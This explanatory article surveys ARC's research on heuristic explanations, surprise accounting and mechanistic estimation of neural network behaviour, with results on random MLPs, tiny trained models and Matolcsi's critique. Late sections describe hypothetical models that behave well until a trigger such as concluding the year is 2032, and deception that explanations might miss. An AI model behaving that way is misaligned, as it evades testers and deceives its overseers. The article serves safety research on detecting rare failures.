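The Alignment Research Center (ARC) funded the Max-of-K proofs but doesn't expect proofs to work for large networks. In *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024), it called provable guarantees unworkable as a long-term goal. It proposed instead to judge explanations by whether they support accurate estimates of a network's average behaviour.

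### Why a lack of structure is hard to prove

A proof has to allow for every way the parts of a network might interact, including ways unrelated to the behaviour in question. ARC argues that proving a lack of structure is hard throughout mathematics. For example, the digits of π look random, so about a tenth of them should be 0, but in 2024 mathematicians considered a proof of this out of reach. ARC's other examples include certain cryptographic hash functions, which scramble data so thoroughly that their outputs look random.

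In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), the ARC researcher Michael Winer asks whether numbers with an even number of prime factors are as common as numbers with an odd number. A natural guess is that each number behaves like a coin flip, which would make the two kinds equally common. Mathematicians have proved that they are in the long run, using fairly advanced techniques. But a developer would need a new, short proof for every trained network.

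### Assuming independence until someone finds a pattern

A heuristic explanation starts from the opposite default, that the parts of a system are unrelated unless someone has pointed out a relationship. It then gives a best guess based on everything pointed out so far. For the digits of π, the guess is that a tenth of them are 0. Unlike a proof, a heuristic explanation is open to revision, because someone may later find a pattern that changes the guess.

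The function with a hundred small terms shows the difference. Their total has to be six standard deviations from its average to flip the sign. If the total is roughly normally distributed, this happens on about one input in a billion. If the terms' signs are independent, the exact figure is about one in 1.8 billion. When the terms are activations inside a trained network, a heuristic explanation can assume they are independent, which a proof can't do.

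The assumption may be badly wrong. If all hundred terms are copies of x₂, the function has the wrong sign on half of the inputs, but the estimate is still one in a billion. The estimate rises to 50% once the explanation includes the fact that the terms are copies.

ARC points out that interpretability researchers already reason this way. In an image network, for example, a neuron that detects curves may feed another curve detector in a later layer, and researchers use the weights between the two to explain the later neuron. They assume, without checking, that no other neuron cancels the signal, because nobody has found one that does.

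Gabriel Wu, a researcher visiting ARC, wrote a heuristic explanation of the Max-of-K network that roughly follows the cubic proof but approximates the error terms instead of bounding them. According to ARC, its estimates are much closer to the true accuracy than the proved bounds are. The cubic bound averages 95.3%, compared with a true average of 99.92%. But it is easier for an estimate to be close than for a bound, because an estimate is allowed to be too high. Running the network on a random sample also gives a good estimate. The cubic proof takes about as much arithmetic as 500 runs, which would typically give the accuracy to within about 0.1 percentage points.

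### Counting surprise

An estimate needs some other test of whether it reflects understanding, since even a lucky guess can be accurate. ARC's 2024 proposal was surprise accounting, which measures how surprising a fact remains once someone has the explanation. An event with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits, so a correct guess about a coin flip has a surprise of one bit. The score is

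total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the fact given the explanation

The first part counts the things in the explanation that happened to work out but could have gone otherwise. The two parts correspond to a proof's length and its tightness, but both are measured in bits, so they can be added. The proof test has no common unit, so anyone comparing a short proof of a loose bound with a long proof of a tight one has to decide how to weigh length against tightness.

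ARC's example is a circuit with eight true-or-false inputs. The inputs feed two halves, each a tree of seven gates, and a final OR gate combines their outputs. The other gates are ANDs and ORs, and some connections have a NOT, which swaps true and false. The circuit looks random, but it outputs "true" for all 256 possible inputs.

With no explanation, each output is like a coin flip that came up "true". The surprise is 256 bits, one for each case a brute-force proof would check.

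The first step is to specify that the last gate is an OR, which takes one bit because it could have been an AND. An OR of two random values is true three-quarters of the time, so each output now has a surprise of log₂(1/0.75), or about 0.415 bits. That is 106.25 bits for 256 inputs, and adding the one bit for the gate gives a total of 107.25.

Each connection in one half has a counterpart in the other, and the NOTs on these pairs follow a pattern. Where the inputs enter, exactly one connection in each pair has a NOT, and in later layers either both have one or neither does. The two halves therefore start from opposite values. Opposite values stay opposite when they pass through an AND in one half and an OR in the other. When both gates are the same type, the correlation disappears on average. Someone who hasn't looked at the gates would expect each case half the time, so the expected correlation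 halves at every layer, from −1 to −0.5, −0.25 and then −0.125 at the last gate.

This negative correlation makes it slightly less likely that both halves are false. The chance that the final OR is true rises from 0.75 to

0.75 + 0.25 × 0.125 = 0.78125

which leaves 91.17 bits of surprise for the 256 outputs. But the explanation now includes 15 pairs of connections that could each have broken the pattern, so it costs 16 bits, and the total is 107.17. The new pattern has barely paid for itself.

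The last step is to check that wherever one half has an AND gate, the other has an OR. Checking the seven pairs takes seven more bits, but it shows that the values stay exactly opposite throughout. One half therefore computes the negation of the other, just as "not a, or not b" is the negation of "a and b". A statement or its negation is always true, so no surprise is left.

| What the explanation points out | Bits for the explanation | Bits left over | Total |
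|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOTs also follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| The ANDs and ORs are also swapped | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The final explanation amounts to a proof. The two before it don't, but they still earn credit in the score. A verifier given only the fact that the last gate was an OR could certify nothing. The example also shows that a pattern can be worth almost nothing by itself and still be essential to the full explanation.

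ARC also uses the score to decide when to stop looking for structure. Its researcher built the circuit by choosing one half at random and making the other its negation, so there was no further structure. For a trained network, ARC compares the explanation's total surprise with the number of bits of selection that training applied to the weights, and counts the network as fully understood if the surprise is no higher. By this standard, a table of memorised facts is a good enough explanation of a network that has only memorised them.

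The score depends on judgements about which alternatives were possible at each step, and those judgements are harder to make for a network than for a circuit of ANDs and ORs. ARC now relies on the score less. In the talk *Low probability estimation* (2025), Jacob Hilton of ARC said that it had always been confusing why an explanation should meet a criterion like bits of surprise. Hilton preferred to define an explanation by what someone can do with it.

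### Competing with random sampling

Under the newer standard, an estimate must do at least as well as random sampling. In *Competing with sampling* (2025), ARC asks for a mechanistic estimate, which is a best guess at a network's average behaviour deduced from the network's structure instead of from sampled runs. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but the main rule is never to assume that unexamined cases resemble examined ones.

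Suppose a network gives 0 or 1 on each of about a million inputs, and a rough analysis of its weights suggests that it nearly always gives 0. Someone runs it on a hundred inputs and gets 1 every time. An ordinary statistician would conclude that the average output is close to 1. A mechanistic estimator updates its estimate only for those hundred inputs and still counts the rest as 0, so it returns 100 divided by a million, or 0.0001. If the network always gives 1, this estimate is far too low. ARC holds that there must then be a reason why it always gives 1, and that the estimator needs an explanation containing that reason. Winer adds that an estimator may examine randomly chosen cases, as long as it doesn't generalise from them without a reason.

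ARC's matching sampling principle is the conjecture that such estimates can always be at least as accurate as sampling in comparable time. Averaging N random runs gives an expected squared error equal to the variance of the output divided by N. The principle states that every network design has an estimator, and every setting of the weights has an explanation no larger than the network, up to a constant factor. With that explanation, the estimator would have an error no greater than sampling's and take no longer than N runs, also up to a constant factor.

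As it stands, this version is too easy to satisfy. The explanation could consist of the right answer, and the estimator could copy it. In the proof test, soundness prevents this. ARC prevents it by asking many questions at once. The network receives two inputs, a context c and an ordinary input x, and the estimator has to estimate the average over x for a context chosen at random. The condition becomes

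average over c of (estimate − true average)² ≤ (average over c of the output's variance) / N

If the context has 100 bits, there are about 10³⁰ possible contexts, each with its own average. An explanation the size of the network can't list all these averages, so it has to contain information that helps estimate most of them. ARC requires accuracy only on average across contexts because a context could encode a complicated program, and an explanation written before anyone chooses the context couldn't explain every such program.

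ARC supports the conjecture with an example. A circuit takes 100 bits and outputs 1 on 49% of inputs, where a simple analysis predicts 50%. Sampling needs about 10,000 runs to detect the difference. The reason for the difference might be that only the first ten bits matter, and the circuit happens to output 1 on slightly fewer than half of their 1,024 settings. Given an explanation that identifies the ten bits, an estimator can check those settings and get the exact answer. With time for only 512 runs, it would check half of the settings and treat the rest as evenly split, which is still better than sampling. More generally, ARC argues that someone who knows a system's structure can choose what to check at least as well as someone who chooses blindly.

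The explanation doesn't have to make sense to a person. ARC expects it to be as large as the network and possibly just as incomprehensible, and only an algorithm has to use it. Gross still hoped that people could learn from compact proofs once the proofs were short enough, but ARC's approach gives up that hope.

### Results for networks with random weights

ARC has had the most success with untrained networks, where there is little structure to find. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied MLPs with random weights. MLPs are simple networks in which every neuron feeds every neuron in the next layer. Their method estimates each output's average over normally distributed inputs from the weights of one particular network, without running the network.

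Their method tracks summary statistics called cumulants from layer to layer. The first-order cumulants are averages, and the second-order ones are variances and covariances. Higher-order cumulants measure how far a distribution departs from a normal one. The network

ReLU(0.5 · ReLU(x₁) − 0.3 · ReLU(x₂))

is small enough to work through. Let x₁ and x₂ be independent and normally distributed, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. ReLU(x₁) and ReLU(x₂) then each have an average of about 0.40 and a variance of about 0.34. From these, the input to the last ReLU has an average of 0.08 and a standard deviation of 0.34. If that input were normally distributed, the final output would average 0.179. The true average is 0.156.

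The estimate is off because a combination of two such neurons isn't normally distributed. A combination of hundreds of neurons is usually much closer to normal, so the method works better in wide networks. Tracking higher-order cumulants reduces the error further but takes more computation. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues proved that, for networks of a fixed depth whose nonlinear steps are polynomials, their best algorithm reaches a given small error faster than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width. They tested it on ReLU networks with 256 neurons per layer.

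| Hidden layers | Best versions compared with sampling, for the same arithmetic |
|---|---|
| 2 | about 1,000 times better |
| 4 | about 10 to 100 times better |
| 8 | worse once they track fourth-order cumulants |

The results are stronger for rare events, which matter most for safety. The researchers had the four-layer networks report whether a value exceeded a high threshold, and let the estimator use about as much arithmetic as 5,695 random runs. With that many runs, sampling is worse than guessing zero for events rarer than about one in 5,695. The estimator's relative error was below 30% even for events a hundred times rarer.

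These comparisons count arithmetic operations. In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026), ARC acknowledges that its programs often take longer to run than sampling, because nobody has optimised them for real hardware. ARC also trained a small network by reducing the estimated error instead of the error on samples, which worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training.

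ARC has tested the same standard on problems outside neural networks. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (2026) covers averages of long products of random factors. One example is the proportion of true-or-false settings that satisfy a random logical formula. Each clause is a factor that equals 1 if the setting satisfies it and 0 if not. The estimator multiplies in one factor at a time and simplifies the result after each step, keeping the information most likely to matter for the remaining factors. It roughly matched or beat sampling on random formulas and on the chance that every neuron in a one-layer random network is active. It fell further behind sampling on the permanents of random matrices of zeros and ones.

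Depth is a problem even in untrained networks. AIcrowd, a platform for research competitions, says ARC's methods break down as networks get deeper. AIcrowd and ARC are running a contest to improve the methods, with at least $100,000 in prizes (*Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, 2026).

### How far have estimates reached trained networks?

ARC compares its plan to a proof by induction. Random networks are the base case, and the inductive step is to update an explanation each time training changes the weights. ARC hasn't found a general way to make these updates. Its current method works for random networks because low-order cumulants capture most of what happens in them, but training can make particular higher-order cumulants important.

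ARC's first experiments on trained models, summarised in *Low probability estimation in language models* (2024), did not favour its own approach. ARC tried to estimate how often small transformers, with one to four layers, would choose a particular unlikely word, such as "tree", on random text. The words' probabilities ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion, and each method could use about as much computation as 100,000 runs of the model. Hilton reported that the best method using the model's internal activations beat plain sampling. But it lost to importance sampling, in which researchers run the model on inputs that make the word more likely and then correct for that choice. The method that used internal activations also relied on sampled runs, so it wasn't mechanistic in ARC's later sense.

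ARC then turned to much smaller models. *AlgZoo* (2026) is a collection of trained networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters. The networks that ARC has studied longest take in a list of numbers one at a time and output the position of the second largest.

| Parameters | Numbers in the list | Accuracy | ARC's best estimate compared with sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | about 99.99% | far more efficient |
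| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | roughly equal |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | has not matched it |

With two numbers, the task is to find the smaller one. The smallest network's answer depends on the sign of a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where a₀ and a₁ are positive coefficients whose values differ across six regions of inputs. In four regions, the larger coefficient is on the side that guarantees the right answer. In the other two, the coefficients differ by only about one part in 2,048, so the network is wrong only in a thin wedge where x₀ and x₁ are nearly equal. The wedge contains 1 in 2π × 2,048 inputs, or about 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the measured error rate. Sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to measure that rate.

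Under surprise accounting, the explanation totals about 40 bits: 14 for checking the signs and sizes of the weights, 4 for comparing the coefficients in four regions, and about 22 for the near-equality in the other two. ARC considers this a full understanding because training probably had to select for about that many bits. The same analysis wouldn't work for a longer list because the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps.

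ARC's researchers explained five of the 16 hidden neurons in the 432-parameter network. One of them stores the largest positive number so far, excluding the latest one. They used the idea to build a network by hand that is 99% accurate. But most of the other 11 neurons have dense connections that nobody has explained, and the researchers couldn't use what they knew to produce a competitive estimate of the network's accuracy. This would be a decent partial explanation by the usual standards of interpretability, but it is incomplete by ARC's. ARC would regard an estimate that matched sampling here as a major breakthrough.

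ARC has also made progress on trained networks with one very wide hidden layer whose first-layer weights stay random. The explanation for these networks is a set of tables describing the trained part, and ARC believes it can learn the tables during training. But in 2025 it still lacked an efficient way to compute the estimate from them. In the abstract of an August 2026 talk, *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, Hilton still called it "surprisingly difficult" to match sampling on the tiny trained models. Winer wrote in 2026 that ARC didn't fully understand even one non-trivial problem that requires finding structure and using it to correct an estimate.

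Compact proofs have so far covered larger trained networks than these estimates have, but the two standards have different requirements. The cubic proof would fail ARC's test because its bound is much further from the true accuracy than a sampled estimate with the same computation would typically be. ARC's estimates, in turn, are not sound, so they would not qualify as proofs.

### When the assumptions are wrong

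ARC wants estimates mainly to find failures too rare for sampling to catch. Hilton's example is a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. Testers may never write an input that triggers this. Suppose an estimator finds that the model misbehaves whenever three internal checks all succeed, and that each succeeds on one input in a million. If the checks are independent, the chance of misbehaviour is one in 10¹⁸, which is too small to measure by sampling. Developers could still train the model to lower that estimate, even though they have never seen the failure.

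The same example shows how an estimate can mislead. All three checks are meant to detect the same fact, so they may well succeed together. The true probability could then be as high as one in a million, a trillion times the estimate, and nothing in the estimate would show that the independence assumption had failed. A proof that used only the three separate probabilities would give an upper limit of one in a million, which is much weaker than the estimate but true.

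ARC replies that a failure of independence has a cause, and that adding the cause to the explanation would correct the estimate. The general idea, which ARC calls the no-coincidence principle, is that any fact that a simple heuristic analysis makes very unlikely has some structural reason. ARC then has to find that reason. It hopes to search so thoroughly that it misses nothing important, but it doesn't yet have a test for whether a search is thorough enough. Developers can check estimates of common behaviour against a random sample, but they can't do this for the rare failures that the method is meant for.

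An explanation may also be false. A sound verifier gives a poor bound when its explanation is wrong, but ARC doesn't require its estimators to check the explanations they are given, partly because some relevant facts can't be checked quickly. If someone tried a huge number of random weight settings and kept the one with the strangest average output, an explanation could include this fact, but an estimator couldn't confirm it without repeating much of the search. ARC would instead trust the procedure that produces the explanation. It wants an algorithm that tracks training, takes about as long as training, and yields accurate estimates on average over the randomness in training.

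Such a guarantee would cover typical training runs but not every network. It would also lack the protection against cheating that Gross valued in proofs, because an unchecked explanation is only as reliable as the algorithm that produced it.

Someone could also hide the structure on purpose. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to rewrite a program so that no one with realistic computing power can learn anything from its code beyond what it outputs. Winer concedes that analysing the finished weights of a network disguised this way would be hopeless. ARC would avoid the problem by recording structure as training creates it, before anyone can hide it. This works only for someone with access to the whole of training, so it wouldn't help a customer who receives finished weights or a company that keeps building on a base model it trained years earlier.

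### What does an explanation have to explain?

David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because of doubts about its plan. Matolcsi's greatest concern in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025) is that some facts about a network have no explanation inside it. For example, a language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because its training text did. The reasons for that lie in American history, so an explanation of the model has to take the fact as given. But if "the model behaves well whenever someone asks it to" could also be taken as given, the explanation would miss the kind of deception it was meant to find. Matolcsi saw no principled way to decide which facts an explanation may take as given.

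A related difficulty is how to allocate computation in the search for explanations. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has learned no theory that connects the two. Deriving both facts from gravity would explain them better. If the search rewards such explanations, it could use up its computation rediscovering physics that the model never learned, without reaching anything relevant to safety.

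Paul Christiano, whose research agenda ARC pursues, replied in the comments on Matolcsi's post in 2026 that ARC had earlier been willing to treat some logical facts as givens, such as the value of a queen in chess. It now aims to explain everything that follows from computation alone, including how much less often a chess program wins after losing its queen. Only facts about the outside world may be taken as given, preferably simple ones such as "Obama follows Barack". "This model always behaves well" would be a poor starting point because it is about as complicated as the model itself.

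Christiano also said that ARC no longer has to decide what deserves an explanation. A network with a trillion parameters would get a single explanation about as large as the network, which should help with typical questions about it. The estimator would handle unimportant details by using more computation on them. Christiano acknowledged that this makes the plan look more ambitious, but argued that it also makes failure easier to detect. How to learn facts about real-world data remains largely unexplored. In an earlier exchange, Hilton had agreed with Matolcsi that no realistic application can avoid this question.

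Matolcsi also doubts the no-coincidence principle. The Hadamard conjecture is that for every multiple of four, there is a square table of +1s and −1s of that size in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expected it to be true, but ARC's researchers couldn't find a simple heuristic argument for it. They had to believe either that the conjecture was false or that everyone had missed its explanation. There is also no formal language yet for heuristic arguments in general. In *David Matolcsi's Shortform*, Matolcsi recalls being unable to tell outsiders what kind of object a heuristic argument is, or what it means for one to explain a behaviour.

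Matolcsi put the chance that the full plan works at about 0%, and wrote that people at ARC usually said 10% to 20%. ARC has recommended the critique to its readers. Both sides agree that a useful test is to explain small networks trained on algorithmic tasks, where every fact is mathematical and nothing has to be taken as given. Winer wrote that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag". Matolcsi would be "extremely impressed" by one method that worked for several networks trained on different tasks. As of 12 November 2026, ARC's blog listed no such method.
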